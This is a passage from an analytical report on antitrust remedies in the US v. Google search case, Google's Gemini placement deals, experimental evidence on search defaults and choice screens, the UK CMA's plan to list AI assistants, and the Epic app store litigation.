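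The yearly limit doesn't give rivals more money to bid with. In the example above, the rival would lose the auction every year instead of once every five years. The limit would help most if a competitor's product or revenue were improving quickly, which is more true of AI companies than of Bing.

### How AI came into a search case

No witness at the 2023 trial testified that AI chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing talked mostly about them. Cue said that Google searches in Safari had declined for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead. But Google's searches had risen by 1.5 to 2% after it added AI summaries to its results, and chatbots were of little use to people looking for a particular website. Mehta concluded that chatbots competed with search engines for some questions but had not replaced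 them, and that Google should not be able to extend its dominance in search to chatbots.

The parties then fought over what counted as an AI product. The plaintiffs' definition would have covered anything that used generative AI, including features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google preferred a short list of named products and mobile apps. Mehta adopted the plaintiffs' wording but narrowed it with a phrase from Google's in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the December judgment. The rules apply to a product if one of its principal functions is to answer questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information. May (2025) reported in *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google* that Mehta also refused to set looser rules for AI products than for search.

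Gemini clearly fits the definition, and so should most general agents, since they answer questions as well as carrying out tasks. But if Google released a separate app that only sorted mail and booked appointments, it could argue that the app fell outside the definition because answering general questions was not among its main functions. Google might then offer phone makers a long exclusive deal for that app without breaching this judgment, although the ordinary law against monopolization would still apply. Mehta wrote the definition to protect competition in search, and it would take another case or a new law to protect competition among agents for its own sake.

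### Why Google kept Chrome and the right to pay

The plaintiffs asked the court to make Google sell Chrome and Chromium and to bar it from releasing another browser without the court's approval. Google makes itself the default search engine in Chrome, the most popular browser, and the plaintiffs argued that a new owner could offer that position to others. They also wanted the court to keep a sale of Android as a possible later remedy.

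Mehta thought the plaintiffs had overreached in seeking a breakup, because Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints. The case concerned Google's contracts with other companies, and nobody had alleged that making Google the default in Chrome was unlawful. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*, the Microsoft decision had called for stronger proof before a breakup, and the plaintiffs had not shown that milder measures would fail.

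Mehta's refusal to ban the payments was more surprising, since they were at the center of the case. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* calls it the most consequential part of the decision, because Google can keep paying for the positions it had unlawfully locked up. Mehta refused because he expected a ban to do substantial, in some cases crippling, damage to companies that depended on the money, and to hurt consumers as well. He didn't consider a partial ban because he had too little evidence about one.

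He also saw less need for a ban than he might have a few years earlier, because investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that competed with search. A rival with that backing can pay for placement out of capital instead of search revenue. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes him as "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if the other remedies don't substantially restore competition.

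In the example, a ban would apply only to Google, so the rival could win over a phone maker that cared mainly about money by offering any part of the rival's $21 or $30. If the phone maker cared more about quality, it would keep Google and receive nothing, and Google would keep the $36. The phone maker would be worse off than before in both cases. Mehta's caution is reasonable if the phone maker cares more about quality, but it barely reduces the incumbent's advantage in bidding.

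### The appeals

Both sides appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the finding that it broke the law. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google as arguing, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." Google's view is that it won the defaults with a better product and a better offer, and Apple's testimony about Bing is good evidence for this. If the argument succeeds, the remedies fall too, including the limits on deals for Gemini.

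Both sides can draw on the same court's Microsoft decision, which let a monopolist pay for distribution but not for the exclusion of a rival. Google can present its revenue share as an ordinary payment for distribution. The plaintiffs can point to the higher rates for phones without a rival search engine, which paid partly for the rival's absence. Apple's contract is harder to classify, because Apple could list other engines and gave Google only the default.

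MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that the federal government wants the court to uphold liability but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing search revenue with Apple and others. The government argues that Mehta made a legal error in refusing to ban the payments. This argument is more promising than disputing his judgment, because appeals courts give trial judges considerable freedom in choosing a remedy but decide questions of law themselves. The states make the same request. They say that without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

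Mehta's own summary of the law could support this attack. He accepted that a company can't escape a remedy by pleading hardship, that a court may forbid otherwise lawful conduct if it was part of an unlawful scheme, and that courts should resolve doubts about remedies against the monopolist. But the hardship that worried him would fall on Mozilla, phone makers and their customers, who had not broken the law. In older decisions, the Supreme Court also told judges to limit the injury to the public. Much may therefore depend on whether a court can spare a monopolist to protect business partners who came to depend on its money through the illegal contracts.

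The government and Google jointly asked for argument in the search appeal as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Meanwhile, they disagree about how to carry out the judgment. Google has told the trial court that enforcers are demanding more than Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

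### Samsung's side button

Google began paying for Gemini's placement on devices while the search case was still running. Its agreement with Samsung took effect on January 1, 2025, covered phones and tablets worldwide, and was to run for three years, with an automatic extension for a fourth. Samsung agreed to preinstall the Gemini app and make Gemini the assistant that opens when the user holds down the side button or says "Hey Google". On phones with the right hardware, Samsung would also install a small version of the model that runs on the device.

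Google's Gemini deal with Samsung differs from a search contract. Google pays Samsung a monthly sum that varies with how much people use Gemini, a bounty for each device activated in the US, and a percentage of Gemini's revenue from ads and subscriptions. At the time of the 2025 hearing, Gemini carried no ads, so the ad share was worth nothing. Samsung needed a reason to sign before Gemini earned much, and Google could use its other income to pay Samsung.

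The outbidding problem is therefore different for assistants. Google could pay more for search defaults because it earned more from each user, but it started well behind in assistants. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024 and Gemini 7%. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini 140 million. A bidding contest based on assistant revenue alone might have favored OpenAI. Google's advantage was the profit from its search business, which the court had found it protected illegally. An AI company can match an offer funded by those profits only with investors' money.

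The Samsung deal is not exclusive. Samsung may work with other AI companies and give them another button, a different spoken phrase or a place on the home screen, and either party could leave each year. Yet Samsung earns more when it puts Gemini on more phones and when people use Gemini more, so it would have a reason to favor Gemini even under a ban on exclusivity. A rival that wants the side button has to make up for Samsung's lost payments, just as Bing would have had to with Apple. Under the one-year rule, Google can't keep the deal's original three-year term, but it can offer the same money each year. Whether such placement explains Gemini's later growth is in dispute.

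Google's contracts with Motorola show how payments can have the same effect as a ban. In a marketing agreement for the second half of 2024, Google paid Motorola to promote its services, including Gemini, and Motorola could not spend that money on promoting other companies' assistants. Another agreement put Gemini on the home screens of four Motorola devices and paid a bounty for each subscription. Motorola could still install competing apps. Its revised search contract also let it remove Chrome or Google's search box from their usual places, but its revenue share would then fall.

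### Perplexity gets a place on a Motorola phone

At the 2025 hearing, Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, testified that Motorola had agreed to preload the Perplexity app on new phones. But the app would not be on the home screen, and users could not call it up by voice. Motorola also built Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot into its own assistant, Moto AI, which has a dedicated button. Perplexity was still negotiating with other phone makers and browser developers.

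Shevelenko blamed Google's contract for Motorola's failure to make Perplexity the default assistant. Motorola's testimony gives this some support, since Motorola had wanted its February 2025 contract to settle whether a partnership with another AI company would breach its agreement with Google. On April 17, days before the hearing began, Google sent Motorola a letter that waived its Google Assistant obligations and confirmed that it could work with others. AT&T and Verizon received similar letters.

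The doubt alone could have hurt a start-up, because a phone maker has little reason to risk its income from Google for a small partner. But Motorola may also have had commercial reasons to keep Perplexity off the home screen. Google estimated that Perplexity handled 30 million queries a day, a small fraction of ChatGPT's total. Perplexity's experience is therefore evidence that unclear contracts can slow a newcomer down, but weaker evidence that Google's contracts were the only thing holding Perplexity back. OpenAI, with a much better-known product, had by then found partners in Apple and T-Mobile.

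### Apple pays for Gemini

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base its own AI models on Gemini and use them in a new version of Siri. Apple pays Google under this agreement, whereas Google pays Apple under their search deal. Press reports before the announcement put Apple's payment at about $1 billion a year, far less than the roughly $20 billion that Google paid Apple for search in 2022.

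Google is a supplier in this deal. Users talk to Siri, and Apple decides what Siri looks like, which apps it can use and where it sends requests. The announcement included no option for users to replace Gemini as the underlying model. Apple already let them turn on ChatGPT for some requests, but that added a second model without removing the first. Apple could eventually replace Gemini, and many users might never notice.

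The December judgment only partly covers this arrangement. Mehta barred Google from signing an exclusive contract with Apple for any Google AI product, in Safari or elsewhere on Apple's devices. But the one-year limit is aimed at payments Google makes for a default position. When Apple pays Google for a component of Apple's own assistant, Google isn't buying a default, so the limit probably doesn't apply.

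Google received search queries through Safari, but it should not receive a stream of Siri requests that it could use to improve its products, because the companies said that the new features would run on Apple's devices and servers. Apple still controls the chokepoint on the iPhone, so OpenAI or Anthropic could win the contract to supply Siri's model without having a direct relationship with Siri's users.

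Apple receives a share of the ad revenue when someone searches Google in Safari and clicks an ad, but if Siri answers the question itself, Apple may receive nothing and has to pay for the computing. Google's payments discouraged Apple from building a search engine, and they could also make it slower to let an assistant take over the most profitable searches, such as those for things to buy. Cue still expected chatbots to move into shopping, because it is lucrative.

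## How much defaults and choice screens change what people use

Google would have little reason to pay billions of dollars a year for default positions if people readily changed them. But people keep defaults for different reasons, and the right remedy depends on which reason is most common. Some people use Google because they prefer it. Others have never thought about the setting, or would like another search engine but find switching too much trouble. Still others believe the alternatives are worse than they are.

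On a choice screen, the user picks a product from a list instead of accepting a default. This overcomes inattention because users have to choose, and it lets them switch with a tap. But it can't correct a mistaken belief about a product the user has never tried, and it won't change what people choose if they really prefer Google.

### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, put the four reasons into one equation. It gives the share of people who use the alternative to their browser's default search engine:

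share using the alternative = (1 − φ) × S(q − σ(1 − δ))

Here φ is the fraction of people who ignore the setting and keep the default forever. The perceived quality gap, q, is how much better people think the alternative is, and is negative if they think it is worse. The effort of switching is σ. People make that effort once but may use the new search engine for years, so the equation multiplies σ by 1 − δ, where δ is the weight they give to the next two weeks relative to the present two. If δ is 0.99, an effort worth $10 counts for only 10 cents in each two-week period. S converts the result into the fraction of attentive people whose own tastes lead them to the alternative.

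Real quality and mistaken beliefs both affect q, so data on which search engine people use can't separate the two. The researchers had to get people to try Bing and see whether they changed their minds.

In March and April 2024 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and 1,461 met all the conditions and stayed until the end, two months later. All of them used Chrome or Microsoft's Edge on a desktop or laptop. Before the experiment, 96% did most of their searches on Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups:

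- The control group learned how to change their bookmarks, which has nothing to do with search.
- The active choice group said which search engine they wanted as their default and got step-by-step help in setting it.
- The default change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them to change back.
- The switch bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then made an active choice, with the same help.

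Only 1.2% of the Google users in the active choice group moved to Bing, even though the researchers asked them to choose a search engine and did most of the work of switching for them. That is about two people out of 149, so the figure is imprecise, but it is clearly small.

Using Bing for two weeks made much more difference. In the switch bonus group, 58% of the Google users offered $10 to switch accepted, and a third of those kept Bing when the money stopped and they had to choose again, which is roughly 19% of everyone who received the offer. When later asked why they had stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Allcott and colleagues count getting used to Bing as a form of learning, but it could also be habit, which would keep people on a worse product just as well as on a better one.

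Inattention helped keep people in the default change group on Bing. Four-fifths of the group accepted the $10 to use it for two days, and 46% of those who accepted were still using it two months later. Some had come to like it, but 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered.

Inattention kept many people on Bing, but making people choose a search engine moved almost nobody away from Google, because most inattentive Google users also think they prefer Google and pick it again when they have to pay attention. Inattention has visible effects once people are using something they wouldn't have chosen. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users are permanently inattentive and that the effort of switching hardly matters.

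Google users varied a lot in how strongly they preferred Google to Bing. Offering them $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31%, so many were close to indifferent. Offering $25, or nearly $2 a day, raised it only to 74%, so about a quarter would not switch even at that price.

The researchers then used their estimates to simulate remedies in the US desktop market, where Bing starts with 11%.

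| Simulated remedy | Effect on market shares | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove inattention, switching effort and mistaken beliefs | Bing rises to 24% | Gain of $6 per person per year |
| Show a choice screen when people install Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 points | Modest gain |
| Make Bing the default in every browser | Bing gains 39 points | Loss of $73 per person per year |
| Make Bing the default, then show a choice screen later | Google loses 15 points | Almost none |
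| Give Bing Google's search results and click data | Very little | Very little |

The delayed choice screen looks best because people choose after they have some experience. It is also the hardest to defend politically, since a regulator would have to move millions of people to a search engine that most of them think is worse, and Microsoft would benefit. The simulation leaves out effects on advertisers and on companies' willingness to invest. Including them might make a less concentrated market look more attractive than it does in the table.

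The study has other limits. It did not cover phones, where changing a default may be harder, and people who take online surveys for money may respond to $10 more readily than others. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had done litigation consulting for Google. The data-sharing result comes from Bing's own logs and rests on strong assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge.

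### How a small nudge can grow

The experiment lasted two months, which was too short for Bing to improve from having more users. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) models what could happen over a longer period. In the model, a dominant search engine competes with a weaker one, each improves as it gains users, and both make all their money from advertisers. If the dominant one is the default, anyone who wants the other has to make a small effort.

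Holding the amount of advertising constant, the default shifts this share of the market:

shift = σ / 2(t − η)

The effort of switching is again σ, the strength of people's personal tastes is t, and η measures how much a search engine's quality rises with its share of users. Suppose t is 1 and σ is 0.05. If search engines don't learn from use, η is zero and the default moves 2.5% of all users to the dominant search engine. If η is 0.8, the same 2.5% move first, but their departure makes the weaker search engine worse and the dominant one better, so another 2% follow, then a further 1.6%, and so on until 12.5% have moved. If η is 0.9, the total is 25%, even though the effort of switching hasn't changed.

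Hovenkamp's results also depend on which company gets the default and on how many devices. When a dominant company is the default on nearly every device, users are usually worse off, because the company can show more ads without losing them and rivals have less reason to invest. Making the weaker company the default everywhere is often worse, since it pushes most people away from the product they prefer. But making the weaker company the default on a single browser can help users of every other browser, because the leader has to compete harder for everyone. Hovenkamp therefore doubts that banning all default deals, or requiring a choice screen on every device, is the best remedy.

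Whether search works this way depends on η, and Allcott and colleagues' evidence suggests that it is small for Bing. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to only 24.8%. They also secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. Users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. If better data improves results only slightly, and better results attract few users, the loop is weak.

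Defaults that keep search data from rivals may harm a newcomer more than they harm Bing. In Bing's logs, each doubling of the number of searches improves results by about the same amount. Google's data would give Bing only a few doublings, while a start-up with a thousandth of Bing's searches is about ten doublings behind Bing. A default that makes little difference to Bing's quality could therefore still stop a start-up like Neeva from getting established.

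### Does AI strengthen the loop?

Santesteban, who has consulted for a client opposed to Google in search and ad technology, argues that defaults may matter more now that search engines write answers. Companies improved traditional search engines mainly by using data on which links people clicked. When a search engine writes an answer, the company can also see whether the person asked a follow-up question, corrected a misunderstanding or went on to buy something. The company that holds the default gets more of these sessions and can use them to improve its search engine faster.

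Santesteban separates the language model from the search system that supplies it with current facts. OpenAI and Anthropic have models as good as Google's, but generally lack an equally large and fresh web index and equally good information about shops and local businesses. Google also handles more than five trillion searches a year and can answer a growing share of them with AI. On this view, Judge Mehta, who let Google keep paying for defaults, was too hopeful in expecting AI to weaken its hold on search.

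The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how strong it is. As Santesteban accepts, any company whose product people talk to gets the same information, and ChatGPT has more users than Gemini as a standalone chatbot. The loop could therefore help OpenAI too. It is also unclear how much a company that already has billions of follow-up questions learns from one more, and the diminishing returns in Bing's logs are a reason to doubt that it learns much.

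Santesteban proposes four measurements that would help settle the matter. The first is how many AI sessions move when a default changes, and whether they stay moved. The second is whether Google's AI answers take users from ChatGPT or only from other search engines. The third is whether Google is paying more for defaults than independent companies can afford. The fourth, and hardest, is whether extra sessions produce better answers. A change of default on a popular phone would provide a natural experiment for the first and perhaps the fourth.

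### What happened when regulators made people choose

Regulators have tried choice screens in several markets, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Google's General Search and Search Advertising Services* (2025) compares the main cases. The most detailed estimates for Android come from the economists Decarolis, Li and Paternollo. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), the UK regulator's first proposal for its own search choice screen, includes their European result.

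| Market | What changed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Windows PCs in the EU, 2010–2014 | Microsoft showed a list of browsers | Internet Explorer's share changed by 1.4–2% |
| Android in Russia, from 2017 | Google ended exclusive deals and offered a choice of Google, Yandex or Mail.ru | Use of Yandex rose by about 10% |
| Android in Turkey | Google had to let phone makers set a rival as the default | About 10% of the market moved to Yandex |
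| Android in the European Economic Area, from 2020 | Google showed a list of search engines on new devices | Google lost 0.5–1.5 percentage points |

Microsoft agreed to show a browser choice screen in a 2009 settlement with the European Commission. An update to Windows 7 later removed the screen, and nobody noticed for 14 months. The Commission fined Microsoft in 2013. The episode is better evidence about monitoring than about choice screens, because it shows that a regulator may know little about a remedy the regulated company runs itself.

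Yandex did well in Russia partly because it was already a strong search engine that many Russians knew. Google also had to change its contracts there when the choice screen was introduced, so the estimate doesn't isolate the screen's effect. In his summary of the research, Hovenkamp treats Turkey as another example of a choice screen, but according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's more detailed account, Turkey changed the contracts and had no screen. Huawei, a popular phone brand there, made Yandex the default, probably partly because US export controls had made it difficult for Google to do business with Huawei.

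Turkey's experience fits Allcott and colleagues' experiment well. Many people kept the new default when a phone maker changed it, as they did in the experiment's default change group. Few Europeans left Google when they had to choose, much like people in the active choice group. The EU and the UK also have no local rival as strong as Yandex.

Google's first European auction made its choice screen less useful than it could have been. From 2020, search engines had to bid for a place on the screen, and winners paid each time a user picked them. Ostrovsky's *Choice Screen Auctions* shows why this is a poor rule. Suppose one search engine earns €10 from each new user but only 1% of viewers pick it, while another earns €4 and 5% pick it. If they pay each time they are picked, the first wins because it can bid up to €10 and the second only €4. If they pay per appearance, a place is worth 10 cents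 to the first and 20 cents to the second, so the more popular one wins. Google's rule therefore favored companies that earned a lot from each of a few users, and gave them a reason to extract more money from those users.

In 2021 Google dropped the auction, made places free and expanded the list to 12. Since March 2024 the DMA has required a broader version that also covers Pixel phones and Chrome on iPhones, iPads and computers. Decarolis and colleagues' estimate covers the screens introduced in 2020, so it doesn't show how well the newer ones work. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute found negligible effects even after the 2021 changes. A year later, the institute's *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026) said the consensus of empirical research was that choice remedies alone had failed to change European markets.

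In 2020 DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promotes itself on privacy, published research suggesting that a well-designed choice screen could cut Google's share of mobile search by around 20%. DuckDuckGo had an interest in the result, and its forecast was many times larger than the effect in Europe.

The CMA objects that the number of people who switch is a misleading measure, since someone who considers the options and stays with Google has still made a choice. Google may also compete harder if it fears losing users. According to the plaintiffs in the US search case, it launched a program called "Go Big in Europe" to stay in users' minds after the European screens appeared in 2020. The CMA's objection is fair, but it makes the remedy hard to evaluate, because a regulator could call almost any choice screen a success if neither switching nor Google's market share counts.

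The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites the same evidence to argue against prompting people to choose. It considers the effects of past screens modest and short-lived, and argues that repeated prompts waste the time of millions of people who have already decided. The CMA assumes that a screen with an explanatory page takes 25 seconds, which is worth about 14 pence at the average UK wage. Drawing on an earlier version of Allcott and colleagues' study, it values a preferred search engine at £149.10 a year. On those figures, the benefit would roughly cover the cost of users' time if one viewer in a thousand found a search engine they liked better.

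The £149.10 figure is probably too high, however, because it comes from Edge users, who valued Bing well above Google. People who switch only because a screen prompted them are likely to care less, as the CMA acknowledges. If 1% of viewers switch, each would have to gain an average of £14 a year to make up for the time all viewers lose. That seems achievable when people see the screen for the first time, but less so when the same people see it every year.

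### Timing, order and eligibility

Poor design explains some of the weak results. Google shows its voluntary UK choice screen when someone sets up a new Android phone. In 2024 only about 40% of the Android devices that could display the screen did so, and more than a quarter of Android users had owned their phone for at least three years. Setup is also a bad time to ask, because people want to start using the phone and have no new experience to base a decision on.

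The choice applies to Chrome and the search bar on the home screen, but not to Circle to Search, which looks up whatever the user circles on the display and always uses Google. Users who change their mind later need four to six steps to switch search engines in Chrome and have to change the search bar separately. The CMA also found that some people confuse search engines with browsers, so they may not know what they are choosing.

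The order of the list matters because few people read all of it. On the UK screen, the five most popular search engines come first, in random order, followed by up to seven others. This helps people find names they recognize but makes it harder for an unknown company to become known. DuckDuckGo reports that its selection rate in France tripled after it entered the top five (EconoTimes, *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens*, 2026). Growing popularity may explain some of the increase, since it would have raised both DuckDuckGo's rank and its selection rate.

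Rules about which companies can appear on a choice screen can limit its effect. Russians could choose Yandex, while Europeans during the auction saw a few high bidders that many had never heard of. No AI service has yet appeared on the UK screen, although a company like OpenAI may be the only challenger to Google that most people know.

### From search engines to assistants

The evidence from search gives good reason to expect that people will try the assistant that opens when they press a phone's side button, and that some will keep using it because they like it or forget to change it. It also suggests that few people would switch if shown a single screen listing unfamiliar assistants. But the size of these effects could be very different for assistants than for search.

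In search, the default was usually also the best-known product. Among assistants, ChatGPT is the market leader, but Gemini has the side button on Samsung's phones. Making Gemini the default is therefore more like making Bing the default search engine than making Google the default. Allcott and colleagues saw the largest movement when Bing was the default, and in Hovenkamp's model a weaker company's default on some devices can increase competition. This counts in Google's favor, at least while Gemini remains behind. Critics can still object that Google pays for the position with profits from a search monopoly, and that the same deals would look quite different if Gemini took the lead.

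A browser's address bar also sends each search to one company, but someone who uses several assistants can set a timer with Gemini by pressing the phone's side button and open ChatGPT to plan a trip. The default may therefore determine only which company gets the quick, less valuable requests.

Allcott and colleagues found that switching search engines took negligible effort. Leaving an agent also means giving up its stored history and connected accounts, which could make an agent's default more powerful than a search engine's. On the other hand, people who barely reacted to badly ordered search results would probably notice if an agent booked the wrong flight, so quality might matter more for agents than it did in the search experiment.

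Researchers could test this with a similar experiment. They would pay people to assign their side button to another agent for two weeks, then help them choose again, and record which agent they used for shopping and bookings as well as for questions. Until someone does this, the search figures shouldn't be used to predict assistants' market shares.

### The UK plan to list AI assistants

The UK may soon produce some evidence too. The CMA gave Google strategic market status in search in October 2025 and proposed a new choice screen in January 2026. In September the CMA (2026) published a revised plan that would include AI assistants that meet its criteria for general search, technology and security. People were increasingly using assistants for search, and Google had been making its search engine more like one. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026)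 reports that in May Google introduced a new search box and made it easier to move from an ordinary search to a conversation.

Under the plan, users would have to choose a search engine when they set up a new Android device or first open Chrome, including on computers and iPhones. People who already have Chrome would see the screen after a major update. The January version would have required everyone to choose again each year, but the September version lets them skip the yearly prompts. This reduces the annoyance ICLE complains of, but the people most likely to skip are those who pay no attention to their search engine.

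The CMA also borrowed from Allcott and colleagues the idea of letting users "test-drive" a search service for at least a week before deciding whether to keep it. This part of the plan fits the experimental evidence best, because it lets people correct a mistaken belief. But participants in the experiment were paid to try Bing, while the CMA's test drive would be voluntary and unpaid. It will probably have a smaller effect, because the people who choose it will mostly be those who were already curious.

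Google objects that AI assistants fall outside the search activity for which the CMA regulates it. The CMA left the Gemini assistant out of that designation, and several publishers and trade groups made the same objection in the first consultation. OpenAI (2026) answers that ChatGPT works much like Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which add AI answers to search and which the CMA already treats as part of search. OpenAI has the better argument, because the designation determines whose conduct the CMA may regulate, and it would be strange if that also prevented people from choosing a different kind of product to do the same job.

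Google also warns that assistants could push smaller search engines off the screen and send less traffic to publishers. The first concern has some basis, because if more than 12 services qualify, five will get a place through popularity and the other seven will be chosen at random. With 20 eligible services, each of the 15 outside the top five would appear on fewer than half the screens, although users could still find them in a longer list.

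DuckDuckGo also objects to how the CMA would measure popularity. For the first six months, the CMA would count downloads from Google's Play Store. People download ChatGPT to write letters and edit pictures as well as to search, so the count could give large AI apps places on the choice screen that their use for search doesn't justify. A survey of what people use for search would be fairer, though slower and more expensive.

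OpenAI supports admitting assistants but doesn't want Google to decide which ones qualify. Under the draft, Google would review applications twice a year and tell the CMA the outcome, according to EconoTimes. Google would be judging its closest competitors under criteria that OpenAI considers too vague. The European auction is a good reason to take this objection seriously. The CMA could address it by making the criteria more precise and hearing appeals quickly, without running the process itself.

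The CMA's plan, if adopted, would cover searches from Chrome and from the search bar on Android phones, but it would not determine which AI agent people use. In the CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary*, one publisher asked what would happen as assistants moved from the browser to the device, and the CMA replied that the rule was about competition in search. A user could therefore pick ChatGPT on the choice screen and still get Gemini when they hold down the side button.

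On November 5, the CMA was still analyzing the responses and expected to decide by the end of the year (Wraight, 2026, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*).

Japan has also adopted choice screens under its Mobile Software Competition Act, and the Japan Fair Trade Commission issued guidelines for the Act in July 2025. Mozilla (2026) drew on its experience with browser choice screens in Japan and the EU when it advised the CMA to test designs on users and coordinate the different screens. Without coordination, people setting up a new phone might have to choose a browser, then a search engine and eventually an assistant, each from a separate list. Many would probably tap the most familiar name each time to get through setup.

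## Fees and ranking: from app stores to shopping through an agent

Once people settle on a phone or an assistant, other businesses have to reach them through it, and the company that controls it can charge for access. App stores are the best-documented example. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple and Google in 2020 over their app stores' rules and fees. The cases show how much of a fee a company can still collect after a court orders it to let sellers avoid paying. AI providers that want to earn money from shopping now face similar choices about whom to admit, what to charge and what to show.

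### How an app store collects its commission

Apple reviews every app before listing it in the App Store and can reject any that break its rules. Review keeps out malware and fraud. It also lets Apple enforce its commercial terms, because in most countries a rejected developer has no other way to get an app onto an iPhone.

Apple's main commercial term is its commission on digital purchases made inside apps. When a user buys a costume in a game, for example, the money normally goes through Apple's payment system. Apple keeps 30%, or 15% if the developer is small, and passes on the rest. It takes no commission on physical goods and services ordered through an app, such as groceries and taxi rides.

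Developers could easily avoid the commission if they could tell users that the same subscription costs less on the web. Apple therefore banned buttons, links and other messages that directed users to another way to pay. Lawyers call such bans "anti-steering" rules. The commission depended on this ban, which Apple enforced through app review, where it could reject an app that contained a forbidden link.

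### Epic v. Apple

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Northern California dismissed Epic's antitrust claims in 2021 and let Apple keep requiring its own payment system inside apps. She ruled for Epic only on the anti-steering rules, finding that they broke California's unfair competition law because they kept users from making an informed choice. She ordered Apple to stop prohibiting links and buttons but did not mention commissions in the injunction.

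In January 2024 Apple began to allow apps in the United States to link to outside payment pages, and charged 27% on anything a user bought within seven days of tapping a link. The rate was 12% for small developers and for subscriptions in their second year, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). The table shows the effect on a $10 sale by a large developer, assuming a 3% card processing fee that the developer pays only on sales outside Apple's system.

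| How the user pays | Apple | Card processor | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the app, 30% | $3.00 | – | $7.00 |
| Through a link, 27% | $2.70 | $0.30 | $7.00 |
| Through a link, 15% | $1.50 | $0.30 | $8.20 |
| Through a link, no commission | – | $0.30 | $9.70 |

At a 27% commission, the developer gained nothing from the link and lost money whenever a buyer gave up on the way to the website. Apple made buyers more likely to give up by restricting how links could look. At 15%, the developer would come out ahead if fewer than about 15% of buyers gave up, and with no commission it could lose more than a quarter of them and still come out ahead. Few developers thought Apple's offer was worthwhile. Gonzalez Rogers noted in a later order that 34 out of roughly 136,000 had applied to use links by May 2024.

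In that April 2025 order, she held Apple in contempt and barred it from taking any commission on linked purchases. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, largely agreed with her in December 2025. In its opinion, included in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026), the court treated the 27% fee as a prohibition in practice. But it thought a permanent ban on commissions went too far. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025) quotes the court as saying that Apple deserves "some compensation for the use of its intellectual property".

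That compensation may be small. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the appeals court noted that Apple's technology for linked purchases mostly serves in-app purchases already, and the court ruled out any payment for the security and privacy features Apple offers for external links. Apple can't charge anything until Gonzalez Rogers approves a rate. iClarified's *Apple Seeks Court Approval for 15% Commission on External App Purchases* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Apple asked for 15% from standard apps, with 10% and 5% for developers in certain programs. Epic argues that Apple's own figures support a rate of zero. By mid-November the two companies were still fighting over documents, and US developers were paying Apple nothing on linked sales.

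Apple has appealed the contempt finding to the Supreme Court, which will hear the case on January 11, 2027. The justices will decide whether a judge can punish a company for violating the spirit of an injunction whose text doesn't mention the conduct. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the court, agrees with Apple that a judge can't, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026). Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026) reports that 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft support Epic. If Apple wins, it will still have to allow links but will have more freedom to charge for them.

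Apple reasonably argues that an order should make clear what it prohibits. The Ninth Circuit answered that an order to allow something implies a ban on defeating it by other means. Whichever side wins, the dispute matters to anyone drafting a rule for agents, because a right to bypass a company's payment system is worth little if the company can set the fee for using that right.

### Epic v. Google and the EU's measures

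Google lost more heavily than Apple, even though Android has always let users install apps from outside Google's store. A jury found in December 2023 that Google had broken antitrust law. According to an Ars Technica article quoted in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026), Google had discouraged phone makers from promoting or preinstalling other stores and had tried to hide it. Apple makes its own phones, so it had no outside phone makers to discourage. The results also differed partly because of the evidence and because a judge decided Apple's case and a jury decided Google's. Still, they suggest that US law is harder on a company that opens its platform and then pays partners to favor it than on one that keeps its platform closed.

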